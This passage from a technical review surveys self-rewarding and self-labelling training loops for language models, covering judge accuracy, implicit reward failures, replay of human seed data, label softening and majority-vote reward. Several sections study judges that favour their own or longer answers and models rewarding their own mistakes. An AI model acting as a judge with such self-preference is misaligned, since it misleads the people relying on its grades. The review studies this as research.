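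They suggest that the judge improved because the model became better at following instructions in general, including instructions to grade. Another possibility is that the loop brought the model closer to the ranking habits of Open Assistant's volunteers, which it had already learned from the seed set. A test on the same volunteers' rankings cannot separate these explanations. It does show that the model could still judge after two rounds of self-training, with no sign of drift from the seed labels on this kind of data.

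Rankings from other sources would be a better test of general judgment. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran a similar loop on two versions of Mistral 7B and tested the judges on RewardBench. The judge built from the base model was right on only about 50% of pairs, and the one built from Mistral's instruction-tuned model on about 60%. These models are a tenth of the size of Llama 2 70B, so the result does not contradict the Open Assistant figures, but it does show that the recipe alone does not guarantee a competent judge.

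The wording of the grading instructions can matter more than the number of training rounds. Yuan and colleagues tested the model trained without grading examples on a different five-point scale, which described each score as a separate category instead of adding up points. With this scale, the model's pairwise accuracy was 26.6%, compared with 65.1% with the additive scale, and its scores correlated negatively with the human ranking. Training on those labels would have pushed the model towards answers people liked less.

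### Implicit rewards on unfamiliar answers

The implicit reward does not depend on a grading prompt, but it has trouble with answers unlike those in its training pairs. In an early study, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared it with an explicit reward model, which has an extra output layer that produces a score. They trained both on the same preference data, using Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma, and tested them on held-out pairs from the training source and on five other datasets. The table shows their accuracies, averaged over the three models.

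| Training data | Implicit, same source | Explicit, same source | Implicit, other sources | Explicit, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (human labels) | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| HH-RLHF (human labels) | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4 labels) | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |

Implicit and explicit reward models perform equally well overall on data like their training data. On other datasets, the implicit reward scores 2.8 points lower on average, but both types drop by at least ten points, so the change of data matters more than the choice of reward model.

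In a self-labelling loop, the answers may change while the prompts stay similar, because the model now writes the answers. Lin and colleagues tested this case by keeping the UltraFeedback prompts and replacing the answers with new ones from Llama 3 8B, which GPT-4 then labelled. The implicit reward again did worse than the explicit one. After two rounds of training, Gemma 2B also had a lower length-controlled win rate with implicit-reward labels (11.13%) than with explicit-reward labels (13.86%).

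Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the weakness to how each reward responds to training. A language model encodes a prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h, called a hidden representation. If that encoding stays fixed, one training step on a pair (x, y_w, y_l) changes an explicit model's reward for some other prompt x′ and answer y′ in proportion to

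⟨ h(x′, y′), h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l) ⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two lists of numbers point in a similar direction. The other answer therefore gains reward if its representation is more similar to the preferred answer's than to the rejected answer's. Since representations capture meaning, a paraphrase of the preferred answer usually gains reward too.

For the implicit reward, similar products appear for every combination of tokens in the two answers, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the tokens. The coefficient is positive when the tokens match and can be negative when they differ, particularly if either would have been likely in the other's place. Training the model to prefer "I agree" may then lower the reward of "That's right", because the two phrases compete for the same probability. In a simplified case with one-token answers, Razin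 and colleagues prove that the implicit reward always stays equal for two tokens missing from the training pairs, which counts as 50% accuracy.

Their experiment with longer answers gave a worse result. They wrote four replies that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases of the same replies, the explicit models ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had led the implicit rewards to score disagreement higher on nearly all the reworded pairs.

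The effect is milder on real preference data, which is more varied than eight fixed replies. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, then had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test answers or translate them into French and Spanish. Explicit reward models were generally more accurate on these versions and on the original test set. On mathematics and code, where the subject changed as well as the wording, implicit rewards did as well or better.

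They also tested a rival explanation, that the implicit reward is harder to learn because the same model has to generate good answers as well as recognise them. They used a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point of a network once and returning to its start, which is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly above the explicit model's 98.0%, although the model could not produce a single correct route. This is possible because the implicit reward measures the relative change in an answer's probability. With β = 0.1, a reward lead of 0.4 requires a correct answer's probability to grow by a factor of only e⁴, about 55, relative to an incorrect one, so an answer that starts with a probability of one in a trillion remains practically impossible to sample.

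These results weaken Kim and colleagues' argument that an implicit reward is suited to the model's own answers because it comes from the same model. In the first round, those answers probably cover similar subjects to the seed pairs but use different wording, and the implicit reward is weakest under those conditions. In later rounds, the mismatch may shrink because the model has trained on its own phrasing, but it has also trained on the first round's mistakes.

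### Two judges inside one model

A model trained with DPO can act as both kinds of labeller, because we can compute its implicit reward and also prompt it for a verdict. Zhou and colleagues compared the two during an ordinary self-rewarding loop on Mistral 7B, in which the prompted judge supplied the training labels. The table shows how often the two labellers disagreed about which answer was better.

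| Round | Pairs from the previous round | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 48.6% | 50.3% |
| 3 | 48.3% | 52.5% |

Two coins would disagree just as often. If the labellers are right with probabilities a and b, and their errors are independent, they disagree on a share

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

of pairs. This equals one half only if at least one of them is guessing. The prompted judge is the likelier culprit, given its accuracy of about 50% on RewardBench. The disagreement on old pairs points the same way. The model had just trained on those labels, so its implicit reward should mostly reproduce them, and Zhou and colleagues infer that the updated judge was contradicting the verdicts of its predecessor.

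Agreement between two labellers is useful when their errors are independent. If one is right on 70% of pairs and the other on 60%, they agree on 54% of pairs, and the agreed labels are right 78% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also found that agreed labels on RewardBench were more accurate than either labeller alone. For the instruction-tuned model, however, the accuracy of agreed labels fell over the rounds of the ordinary loop.

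Their own method uses DPO only on agreed pairs and adds a training term that pushes the two labellers to give the same label confidently. To measure each part's effect, they ran the third round several times from the same second-round model, which had a length-controlled win rate of 18.49%. The full method reached 24.92%. DPO on agreed pairs without the extra term reached 22.69%, a gain of 4.2 points, and the extra term without DPO on agreed pairs reached 22.43%. But the starting model had already been through two rounds of the full method, and none of these runs trained on the disagreed pairs, so it remains uncertain how much filtering for agreement would help in an ordinary loop.

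Pushing two labellers to agree could also make them share the same mistakes. In this experiment, accuracy on RewardBench improved along with agreement, so this did not happen overall. But Zhou and colleagues had to add a length penalty because both labellers favoured longer answers, and comparing their labels could not reveal this error. CREAM, a related method, checks consistency between rounds instead of between labellers.

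### Self-preference bias

A judge that often picks its own answers over another model's may be biased, or its answers may be better. One way to measure the bias is to take the rate at which the judge picks its own answers and subtract the rate at which people pick them on the same pairs. If the judge picks its own answers 70% of the time and people pick them 60% of the time, the measured bias is 10 percentage points. The result depends on whose preferences are used for comparison, and people disagree about summaries and essays.

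*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) avoids this difficulty by using mathematics, factual questions and code, where researchers can check which answer is right. Much of the self-preference of capable models was justified, because their own answers were more often correct. Harmful self-preference remained when the judge's own answer was wrong. In those cases, stronger models preferred their own answers more often than weaker models did, although they had fewer wrong answers. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced harmful self-preference.

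Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) argued in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that quality does not fully explain why models favour their own text. They fine-tuned models to recognise their own summaries and found that self-preference grew in line with this ability. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) offered a simpler explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. The judges they tested gave higher scores than people did to text that the judge found predictable, whether or not the judge had written it. A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, so the model can favour that writing without recognising it.

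The difference between these explanations matters for self-labelling. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so a fixed bonus for its own work would raise both scores equally and leave the label unchanged. A bias toward predictable text can change the label, because one sample is nearly always more predictable than the other, and a judge with this bias partly follows the log-probability rule. Failure to detect its own mistakes can also change the label, because a model that has learned a false claim is likely to write it often and to score it favourably when grading.

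Self-preference can also distort AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo both generates the baseline answers and judges the comparisons. A bias towards its own answers would lower every tested model's win rate.

### Labels from a weaker model, tested on new preferences

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested a single step of labelling and training with explicit reward models. They trained a small teacher model on half of a dataset's original labels and had it relabel the other half. They then trained a larger student model only on the teacher's labels. They ran tests on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness.

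The table shows accuracies for a 1-billion-parameter Llama teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student. The last column shows the accuracy of the larger model when trained on original labels from the same source. Each "others" row shows the average accuracy on the two remaining helpfulness datasets.

| Source and test data | Teacher | Student | Larger model, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 (human labels), same source | 74.0% | 75.7% | 79.3% |
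| HelpSteer3, others | 58.4% | 61.6% | 67.2% |
| Anthropic Helpful (human labels), same source | 69.5% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Anthropic Helpful, others | 64.9% | 69.7% | 69.6% |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4 labels), same source | 74.9% | 76.7% | 77.3% |
| UltraFeedback, others | 63.3% | 66.5% | 68.0% |

In every row, the student is more accurate than the teacher that labelled its data. Some of the teacher's errors must have been inconsistent enough for a larger model not to learn them. The pattern is less reliable in another model family, Qwen3, where the student was less accurate than its teacher on held-out pairs from two of the three helpfulness sources.

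A student's accuracy on the dataset it was trained on is a poor guide to its accuracy on other datasets. Averaged over helpfulness and harmlessness data and both model families, the student scored 1.0 point below a model of the same size trained on original labels when tested on its source dataset. On a new dataset, it scored 6.4 points below a model trained on that dataset's own labels. Le and colleagues split this gap into 5.2 points that would have remained even with original labels from the old source and 1.2 points added by the teacher's labels. Most of the loss therefore came from training on one set of preferences and testing on another.

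The larger Llama model agreed with Anthropic's human labels on 72.6% of helpfulness pairs after training on those labels, but on only 64.7% after training on UltraFeedback's original labels, which came from GPT-4. The gap is relevant to loops that start from GPT-4's labels. Differences between GPT-4's preferences and people's may explain only part of it, because the two datasets also have different prompts and answers.

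The longer answer was preferred in 59% of pairs in Anthropic Helpful, but in only 34% of pairs in RAIL, one of the harmlessness datasets. A labeller that learned to favour length from the first dataset would do worse than chance on the second.

Le and colleagues reduced the loss from weak labels by penalising the student when its hidden representations moved too far from those of the original pretrained model. The penalty cut the 1.2 points to 0.2 but could not reduce the other 5.2. Their students did not label any further data, so the study measures what one generation of labels passes on, but not several.

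### Random and systematic errors

Two labellers can be equally accurate and affect training very differently. Suppose both are right on 80% of pairs. The first makes its mistakes at random, so on any kind of pair about 80 labels in 100 are right and 20 are wrong. The wrong labels cancel 20 of the right ones, and the model learns the correct preference at about 60% of full strength. The second labeller is always wrong on the fifth of pairs where the shorter answer is better, and always right on the rest. Training on its labels makes the model worse on those pairs, and adding more of them makes the damage more certain.

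Noise in a judge's sampled scores and in image rewards is mostly random, so averaging repeated scores reduces it. A judge's tendency to favour the answer it reads first is systematic within one prompt, but researchers can largely remove it by presenting the answers in both orders. Zhou and colleagues did this with two differently worded prompts, and using a single prompt instead lowered the win rate from 24.92% to 23.84%.

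The larger errors in these studies are systematic, so repeating the test would tend to produce the same wrong labels. They come from the badly worded grading scale, the implicit reward's reversal on paraphrases, the preference for long or predictable text, and the judge's own factual errors. The seed labellers' preferences also cause systematic errors when the goal is to please someone else. Averaging does not remove any of these errors, so they can accumulate from round to round.

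A small seed set can also turn random errors into systematic ones. Suppose that 50 of 2,000 seed pairs compare a formal answer with a casual one, and that people have no preference between the two. Chance alone will produce a split of 29 to 21 or wider about one time in three. The seed-trained model may learn this chance split as a mild preference, which the implicit reward will then apply to thousands of new pairs. Fresh noise in later rounds tends to cancel out, but replaying the same 2,000 seed pairs repeats the original error, so correcting it requires new human labels.

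## Tests of mixing in human data and other anchors

Researchers have tried to stop errors from building up in a self-labelling loop by mixing seed pairs into later rounds, scoring outputs against a fixed reference model, dropping or softening doubtful labels, or asking people for more labels. The clearest evidence that a safeguard works comes from running the same loop with and without it.

A safeguard can keep the model agreeing with people about which outputs are better, and it can also protect general skills such as arithmetic and factual knowledge. The two effects need separate tests, because a model can keep its skills while its preferences drift away from people's.

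### Mixing seed pairs into each round of SAIL

SAIL, the image loop, builds the training set for each round by the rule

D_mix = α D_new + (1 − α) D_seed

where D_new is the set of pairs that the model has just generated and labelled, D_seed is the human seed set, and α is the generated share. The idea comes from experience replay, a reinforcement-learning technique that reuses stored data from earlier training. He and colleagues set the "mix ratio" of human and generated data to 0.25, which could mean at least three things. The table assumes that every generated pair enters training.

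| Meaning of 0.25 | Human share | Human pairs in round 1 | Human pairs in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pairs are 25% of the mixture (α = 0.25) | 75% | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Human pairs are 25% of the mixture | 25% | 3,333 | 6,667 |
| One human pair for every four generated pairs | 20% | 2,500 | 5,000 |

With α = 0.25, three rounds would go through the 50,000 seed pairs about three times. Under the other readings, the three rounds would use only a quarter to a third as many human pairs as the seed set contains. Even a human share of 75% is below the 87.5% that the stability theorem requires when a loop picks the best of eight outputs.

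To test the effect of mixing, He and colleagues ran round 2 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without the seed pairs.

| Stage | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 20.89 | 0.1137 | 26.49 |
| After round 2, with mixing | 20.95 | 0.1729 | 26.65 |
| After round 2, without mixing | 20.86 | 0.1564 | 26.55 |

Without mixing, the model still improved on two of the three scores, although the paper describes a "significant performance drop". It kept about 70% of the round's gain in ImageReward and 40% in HPSv2. Only PickScore fell, by 0.03 points, which corresponds to a preference of about 51% to 49% for the round 1 model. The mixed model's PickScore is 0.09 points higher than the unmixed model's, which corresponds to a preference of about 52% to 48%. These differences are small and come from one run on 500 prompts, but the drop in PickScore is worth noting because PickScore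 is the best available check for drift from the seed set.

He and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that the unmixed model overfits to pairs it is already confident about, which would be self-confirmation. Images generated from different random noise start to look alike, and reward scores (presumably the probability that the preferred image is better) climb above 90%. The second is that the model becomes worse at telling good images from bad ones, which would be catastrophic forgetting. The main text gives no figures for this decline, although about 800,000 human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic were outside the seed set and could have been used to measure it.

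The mixed model may also have done better for a simpler reason, which is that it had more training on human labels. At the start of each round, SAIL makes the current model the new reference for training. DPO then treats a replayed seed pair as if the model had never learned it, and gives it the same weight as a new pair. Replay therefore adds training on human labels, as well as preventing the model from forgetting what it learned from them. To check this explanation, He and colleagues could have given the seed-trained model the same number of extra steps on seed pairs alone.

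### Replay in two language-model studies

Replay has a larger role in DICE, the method of Chen and colleagues, because labelling against the model from one round earlier leaves out the effect of the original preference training. The original labels can then enter later rounds directly only through replay. In SAIL, the model's own labels probably carry some of the seed signal too.

The replayed pairs in DICE come from UltraFeedback, so they preserve GPT-4's preferences rather than people's. Chen and colleagues report gains of more than 8 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for the models they tried. Those results are for the full method, which also corrects the labels for length, so they don't isolate the effect of replay.

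Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, used replay to protect general skills. To teach language models to answer questions about new facts from memory, they first trained the models on text containing those facts, then ran one round of preference training on pairs of a reference answer and the model's own answer. They labelled the reference answer as preferred when the model's answer was wrong, and the model's answer as preferred when it was correct. They added 43,835 human-labelled pairs, unrelated to the new facts, from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

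Yamamoto and Kawahara set the replay share to one half, but the number of pairs implies a different share in each experiment. Replay made up about 45% of the preference data in the first experiment, which used questions about 265 stories and articles. It made up only about 10% in the second, which used facts that change over time and had 387,287 new pairs. The average score on six general benchmarks fell during preference training by 0.8 points in the first experiment and 1.3 points in the second. This suggests that a small share may be enough, but the experiments also differed in model version, learning rate and length of training. Neither had a run without replay, and Yamamoto and Kawahara say they did not separate its effect from that of DPO's own pull towards the reference model.

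Their results show why general benchmarks cannot replace other tests. For comparison, they trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on the changing facts with standard DPO, which always prefers the reference answer. Its average general score rose from 67.3% to 68.2%, but its overall accuracy on questions about the new and old facts fell from 84.4% to 48.5%. About 87% of the model's own answers had been factually correct, and DPO made them less probable because it preferred reference answers written in a different style. Similarly, a loop could keep its benchmark scores while losing the preferences in its seed set.

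### Which reference model the labeller uses

Replay adds human labels to the training data. Using the starting model as a fixed reference instead keeps their influence in the labeller's scores. These scores come from comparing the labeller with the starting model, so they still reflect the changes made by training on human labels in the seed round.

In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim and colleagues tested this by starting each run of round 2 from the same round 1 model and varying the labelling rule. They switched off label softening in all the runs.

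| Reference for labelling | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 2 | 10.57% | 11.89% | 2,147 |
| Starting model | 15.08% | 19.56% | 2,772 |
| Previous model | 13.73% | 17.66% | 2,757 |
| No reference | 12.83% | 12.35% | 1,768 |

The starting model gave the best result, which is expected if the seed signal helps. But it led the previous model by only 1.35 points, not much more than chance could produce on 805 prompts, and each rule had only one training run. The previous model may also do fairly well because round 1 trained on labels that reflected the seed set, so the changes from that round carry the seed signal indirectly.

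Without a reference, the labeller uses the log-probability rule, which favours short answers, and the average answer length fell by 18%. The length-controlled win rate still rose by 2.26 points, half the gain with the starting model as the reference. Having a reference therefore accounts for at most about half of that larger gain.

GPT-4 both labelled the seed pairs and judged these comparisons, so the win rate partly measures whether the model still matches GPT-4's preferences. This makes it a better guide to drift here than it would be if humans had labelled the seed pairs. Kim and colleagues did not use the comparison to test general skills. The fixed reference also preserves unwanted tendencies in the seed set, and the answers labelled against the starting model were the longest in the comparison.

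### Dropping doubtful labels

The simplest way to handle doubtful labels is to leave them out. He, Wang and colleagues did this in their semi-supervised reward model, keeping only labels with at least 0.8 confidence. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, this means the two responses' rewards must differ by at least log 4, or about 1.39. They tested the model on RewardBench, which suits a labeller because it measures preference judgments rather than general skills. But the gains reflect the whole method, including the self-made labels, so the effect of the filter can't be separated out.

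A fixed threshold becomes less strict if the model grows more confident without becoming more accurate. In the idealised two-answer calculation with the implicit reward, each round doubles the gap between the answers. A gap of 0.4, which gives a confidence of 0.60, grows to 1.6 after two rounds. That raises the confidence to 0.83, above the 0.8 threshold, without any new evidence. Researchers can avoid this by adjusting the model's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out human pairs before each round.

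In *SeRA*, Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2024) keep the preference pairs with the largest implicit reward margins, meaning the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. They also use implicit rewards to label new answers from the model. A large margin could reflect the latest model's bias, so they combine margins from successive models. They report improvements on instruction-following tests with several preference datasets and training methods. These tests measure how well the final answers satisfy a judge, which is closer to the preference signal than to general skills. Combining margins only helps against errors that change from round to round, so if every model favours long answers, a long answer can still have a large margin.

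Filtering also cannot remove a bias that the remaining pairs share. In the experiments by Yamamoto and Kawahara, reference answers and model answers differed in length and wording on almost every pair. Dropping the pairs in which both answers were correct would still leave the model to learn the reference style from the rest. This is why they reversed the labels on those pairs instead, with a weight of

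w = p / (1 − p)

where p is the share of pairs in which the model's answer was wrong. If one third of the answers are wrong, w is 0.5. The other two thirds, at half weight and in the opposite direction, cancel the push towards the reference style. The calculation holds for the average update at the start of training and assumes that the difference in style is the same in every pair.

On the changing facts, one Llama model reached 98.2% accuracy with these reversed labels and 73.8% with standard DPO. The evidence from the story questions is less clear. The paper reports that removing the reversal cuts accuracy from 59.17% to 55.82%, but the lower figure comes from a run with twice the learning rate. At that higher rate, the method with reversal scored 56.61%, only 0.79 points more, which is well within the variation between training runs. At the lower rate, standard DPO scored 56.01%, compared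 with 59.17% for the method with reversal, which is better evidence that reversal helps. The method also needs a reference answer for every question and an outside model to judge factual agreement, so a self-labelling loop could not use it without extra supervision.

### Softening labels

Softening a label keeps the pair in training but limits how certain the model becomes about it. Kim and colleagues soften only the labels with the lowest confidence scores, which moves about 1% of the total label weight to the opposite answer. Softening slightly raised the win rate and reduced the average answer length from 3,204 to 3,043 characters, and to 2,884 with the extrapolated confidence measure. These results concern GPT-4's preferences, not general skills.

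Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *CREAM*, soften every label by an amount that depends on how consistently successive models rank the same answers. Their seed set contains about 3,400 human-written examples for imitation rather than preference pairs. Each round has the following steps:

1. The current model samples five answers to each prompt.
2. The current and previous models each rank the answers by implicit reward, measured against the model from before the seed stage.
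3. The researchers calculate Kendall's τ for each pair of rankings. It is 1 if the rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
4. They convert τ to a scale from 0 to 1 and average it over all prompts, which gives the consistency rate C.
5. They train on the best and worst answers with the loss

L = C × L_DPO(best beats worst) + (1 − C) × L_DPO(worst beats best)

For a single pair, this loss is smallest when the model gives the best answer a probability C of beating the worst. With C = 0.9, training stops widening the gap between the two answers once that probability reaches 90%, whereas ordinary DPO keeps widening it.

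Wang and colleagues tested the method on questions about school science, everyday social situations and arithmetic. After the seed stage, Llama 3 averaged 80.24% accuracy across five benchmarks, and Llama 2 averaged 49.35%.

| Labels or safeguard | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 | Llama 2, round 1 | Llama 2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-made labels, no safeguard | 80.99 | 80.71 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
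| Penalty for moving from the reference model | 81.03 | 81.81 | 48.40 | 48.08 |
| Softening by a fixed amount | 80.89 | 81.29 | 48.22 | 49.95 |
| CREAM | 81.72 | 83.37 | 48.83 | 50.51 |
| Outside reward model and benchmark answers | 83.09 | 82.12 | 58.86 | 59.35 |

CREAM prevented a large loss on Llama 2 and brought a moderate gain on Llama 3. The unprotected loop also used the starting model as a reference when labelling answers, so a fixed reference alone did not prevent the loss. After five rounds on Llama 3, the unprotected loop's score had fallen to 68.59%, while CREAM's was 82.73%. These benchmarks measure general skills, and the loop's training prompts included questions (but not answers) from the benchmarks' training sets.

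The tests of preference are less extensive. After round 2, GPT-4o preferred CREAM's answers in 34% of comparisons and the unprotected loop's in 21%, and the rest were ties. CREAM also ranked answers more accurately than the unprotected loop on RewardBench and on a set with known correct rankings, though its accuracy did not exceed 70% on either.

CREAM probably doesn't work by identifying unreliable pairs. It uses one consistency rate for the whole dataset, so it softens the labels of clear and doubtful pairs equally. When Wang and colleagues used a separate rate for each prompt, accuracy on Llama 3 was lower in both rounds, at 81.16% and 82.24%. Most of the benefit may therefore come from limiting the model's confidence in general. Wang and colleagues suggest that averaging across the dataset gives a less noisy estimate of uncertainty.

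Another problem is that in the first round, the previous model is also the reference model, so every answer gets an implicit reward of zero. Wang and colleagues therefore rank its answers by log-probability instead. The resulting consistency rate on Llama 3 was only 0.39. They consider this acceptable, but any rate below 0.5 gives the reversed label more weight than the original. If training followed the published algorithm, the first round pushed the model away from its own labels on balance. Accuracy still rose by 1.48 points, about twice as much as with the original labels, so the gain on these benchmarks in that round may have depended little on whether the labels were right.

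High consistency also does not prove that labels are correct, because two models with the same bias would agree. After round 2, CREAM and its predecessor chose the same best and worst answers for 59% of prompts, compared with 12% in the unprotected loop and 5% by chance. Wang and colleagues also tried measuring consistency in the first round against an outside reward model, which raised Llama 2's average from 48.83% to 50.16% but made almost no difference on Llama 3 (81.58% against 81.72%). An independent check may matter more for weaker models, whose own labels are less reliable.

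### Why training on a model's own samples may reduce forgetting

The loop may already be partly protected against losing general skills, because the model trains on its own outputs. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that, at similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's earlier abilities than training on a fixed set of answers did. The amount of forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the trained and original models' outputs on the new task.

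An invented example shows why training on a model's own samples can change it less than training on other data. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, one correct answer 40% of the time and a different correct answer 10% of the time. Training only on its correct samples would move the probabilities of the two correct answers towards 80% and 20%. At those probabilities, the KL divergence from the original model is log 2, or 0.69. Imitating a dataset that always gives the less common correct answer would also lead to perfect accuracy, but with a divergence of log 10, or 2.30. Training on the model's own samples tends towards the solution closest to its existing behaviour.

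Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from learning which answers to avoid. Training only on the model's own correct samples still caused relatively little forgetting. A method that used rejected answers from a fixed dataset behaved more like ordinary imitation. So the source of the answers seems to matter more than whether training uses negative examples.

Self-labelling loops only partly meet these conditions. They sample new answers at the start of each round, but the model changes as it trains on them. Most also replace the training reference after each round, so many small changes can add up. General skills can still decline, as they did when Yuan and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on its own answers. Meta's developers also saw Llama 2 lose skills such as rhyming before they mixed in samples from earlier rounds.

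*RL's Razor* also says little about the human preference signal. A small KL divergence means the model has stayed close to its earlier behaviour on the measured task, but the labels it was trained on may still be wrong. Seed pairs often contain outputs from other models, so replaying them may preserve human preferences while pulling the model further from its own outputs. A test of replay should therefore measure both agreement with people and general skills, at several proportions of human data.

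### Where to spend further human labels

New human labels can correct mistakes in old labels and cover outputs that appear only in later rounds, which replaying the old labels cannot do. Because new labels cost money, it matters which pairs people see. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, compared ways to choose pairs for labelling during repeated preference training. They ranked pairs by the difference in implicit reward between the two answers. Labelling pairs with small differences generally worked better than labelling random pairs or those with large differences. When they divided a labelling budget over several rounds, spending more of it early worked better. They judged these strategies by the performance of the resulting models, so the study does not directly show which one best prevents drift.

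Asking people to label pairs with small differences is consistent with *SeRA*, which keeps pairs with large differences, because *SeRA* relies on the model's own labels. If the model's confidence is accurate, people would correct about 45 of 100 labels made with 55% confidence, but only 5 of 100 made with 95% confidence. It therefore makes sense to let the model label the clear pairs and ask people about the close ones. People may also disagree about close pairs, so each one may need several votes.

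This division fails when the model is confidently wrong, because people would never see those pairs. Developers could reserve part of the budget for pairs chosen at random from the latest round. If the labeller is right about 80% of the time, 200 random pairs would estimate its accuracy with a standard error of just under 3 percentage points. Developers could also use these pairs to test directly for drift.

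The advantage of early labels fits how the implicit reward amplifies what the model has already learned. In the idealised two-answer calculation, a correction of 0.1 in log-odds made before round 1 grows to 0.8 after three rounds, while one made before round 3 grows only to 0.2. But early labels cannot reveal problems that emerge later, such as answers that keep getting longer, so some of the labelling budget should be saved for the final rounds.

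## What happens when the loop runs for many rounds

Most seed-set experiments stop after two or three rounds, so they cannot show whether early gains last. One exception is the five-round test of CREAM, in which the loop without a safeguard lost accuracy. Researchers have run much longer loops in mathematics, where they can check every answer and count how often a model rewards its own mistakes. Others have trained models on their own text for ten or twenty rounds to see which patterns in the text become more common or disappear.

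### Majority-vote reward

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, describe a loop in which a model labels its answers to mathematics problems by taking a vote:

1. The model samples several answers to each problem, usually between 16 and 64.
2. A program reads the final result from each answer and finds the most common one.
3. Answers with that result get a reward of 1, and all others get 0.
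4. Reinforcement learning makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and the rest less probable.

Training reinforces or discourages each answer according to the difference between its reward and the average reward for that problem. If 20 of 32 answers agree, the average is 0.625, so each of the 20 gets +0.375 and each of the other 12 gets −0.625. If all 32 agree, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

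Majority voting needs answers that a program can compare, so it works for equations but not for essays. It uses no human seed set, and its labels change at every training step, so each step is a very short round. The vote rewards whatever the model already answers most often, so it resembles the log-probability rule more than the implicit reward.

In preference loops too, the main risk is that the model being trained also supplies the labels. Voting may help less than it does in mathematics, where wrong answers are often scattered over many values, so the right one can win with well under half the votes. Preferences don't have this advantage, and a bias towards long answers affects nearly every prompt in the same way.

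When the right answer has only one wrong rival, the vote exaggerates small leads. A right answer with a probability of 60% wins a vote of 32 about 87% of the time, but one with a probability of 40% wins only about 13% of the time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) offers a proof that training on this reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer to a problem towards 100%, whether or not that answer is right.

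### Why voting can improve the vote itself

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL; Zuo and colleagues, 2025) applies this reward to the problems in a test without using their answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites its result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on the 500 problems of MATH-500. The most common of 64 answers was right on 66.4% of problems before training and 85.2% after.

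Sharpening alone cannot explain this. If training only made the model more likely to give its most common answer to each problem, the accuracy of single answers would rise to match that of the majority vote, which would stay at 66.4%. The majority answer must have changed on some problems.

Wilson and colleagues explain this by noting that each training step adds up the updates from many problems and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. In the models they measured, a problem's own answers accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first batch of one run, the vote was wrong on 76 problems, but they estimate that the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of those problems.

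Wrong labels do little harm if they push in unrelated directions, because the pushes largely cancel. Wilson and colleagues measure the sideways push R, relative to the update from correct labels, as

R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

B is the number of problems in the batch, and ε is the share with wrong labels. For one problem, s_e is the typical size of the error and s_g is the typical size of the correct push. ρ_e measures how closely the errors align across problems, and ρ_g measures the same for the correct pushes.

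Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, the typical sizes are equal and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, increasing the number of problems from 256 to 2,560 reduces the sideways push from 22% to 8% of the correct update. If the errors align with ρ_e = 0.045, the same increase reduces it only from 47% to 45%.

Their test results match the formula. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct labels left the direction of the update intact. Flipping the same share by a single rule, which penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones on every problem, destroyed it. Labels from a learned reward model also gave a measurably worse direction, because such a model gives higher scores to the same kind of answer on every problem. Preference loops may have the same problem, since their labellers are biased towards length.

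The result compares individual updates, not whole training runs. Training on correct answers still gave better final results than training on votes. At step 20 of one run, after about 5,000 problems, the errors were still about as unrelated as random rewards, but longer runs by other researchers have failed badly.

### Early improvement, then collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems, with 16 problems per step and 32 answers per problem, and tested it on three held-out sets of competition problems. With each training set, training on answers chosen by vote roughly doubled the starting model's average accuracy at its peak. With MATH (12,000 problems) and older AIME competition problems (919), this method matched the peak accuracy of training on correct answers. With DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it reached about 75% of the final accuracy of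 training on correct answers.

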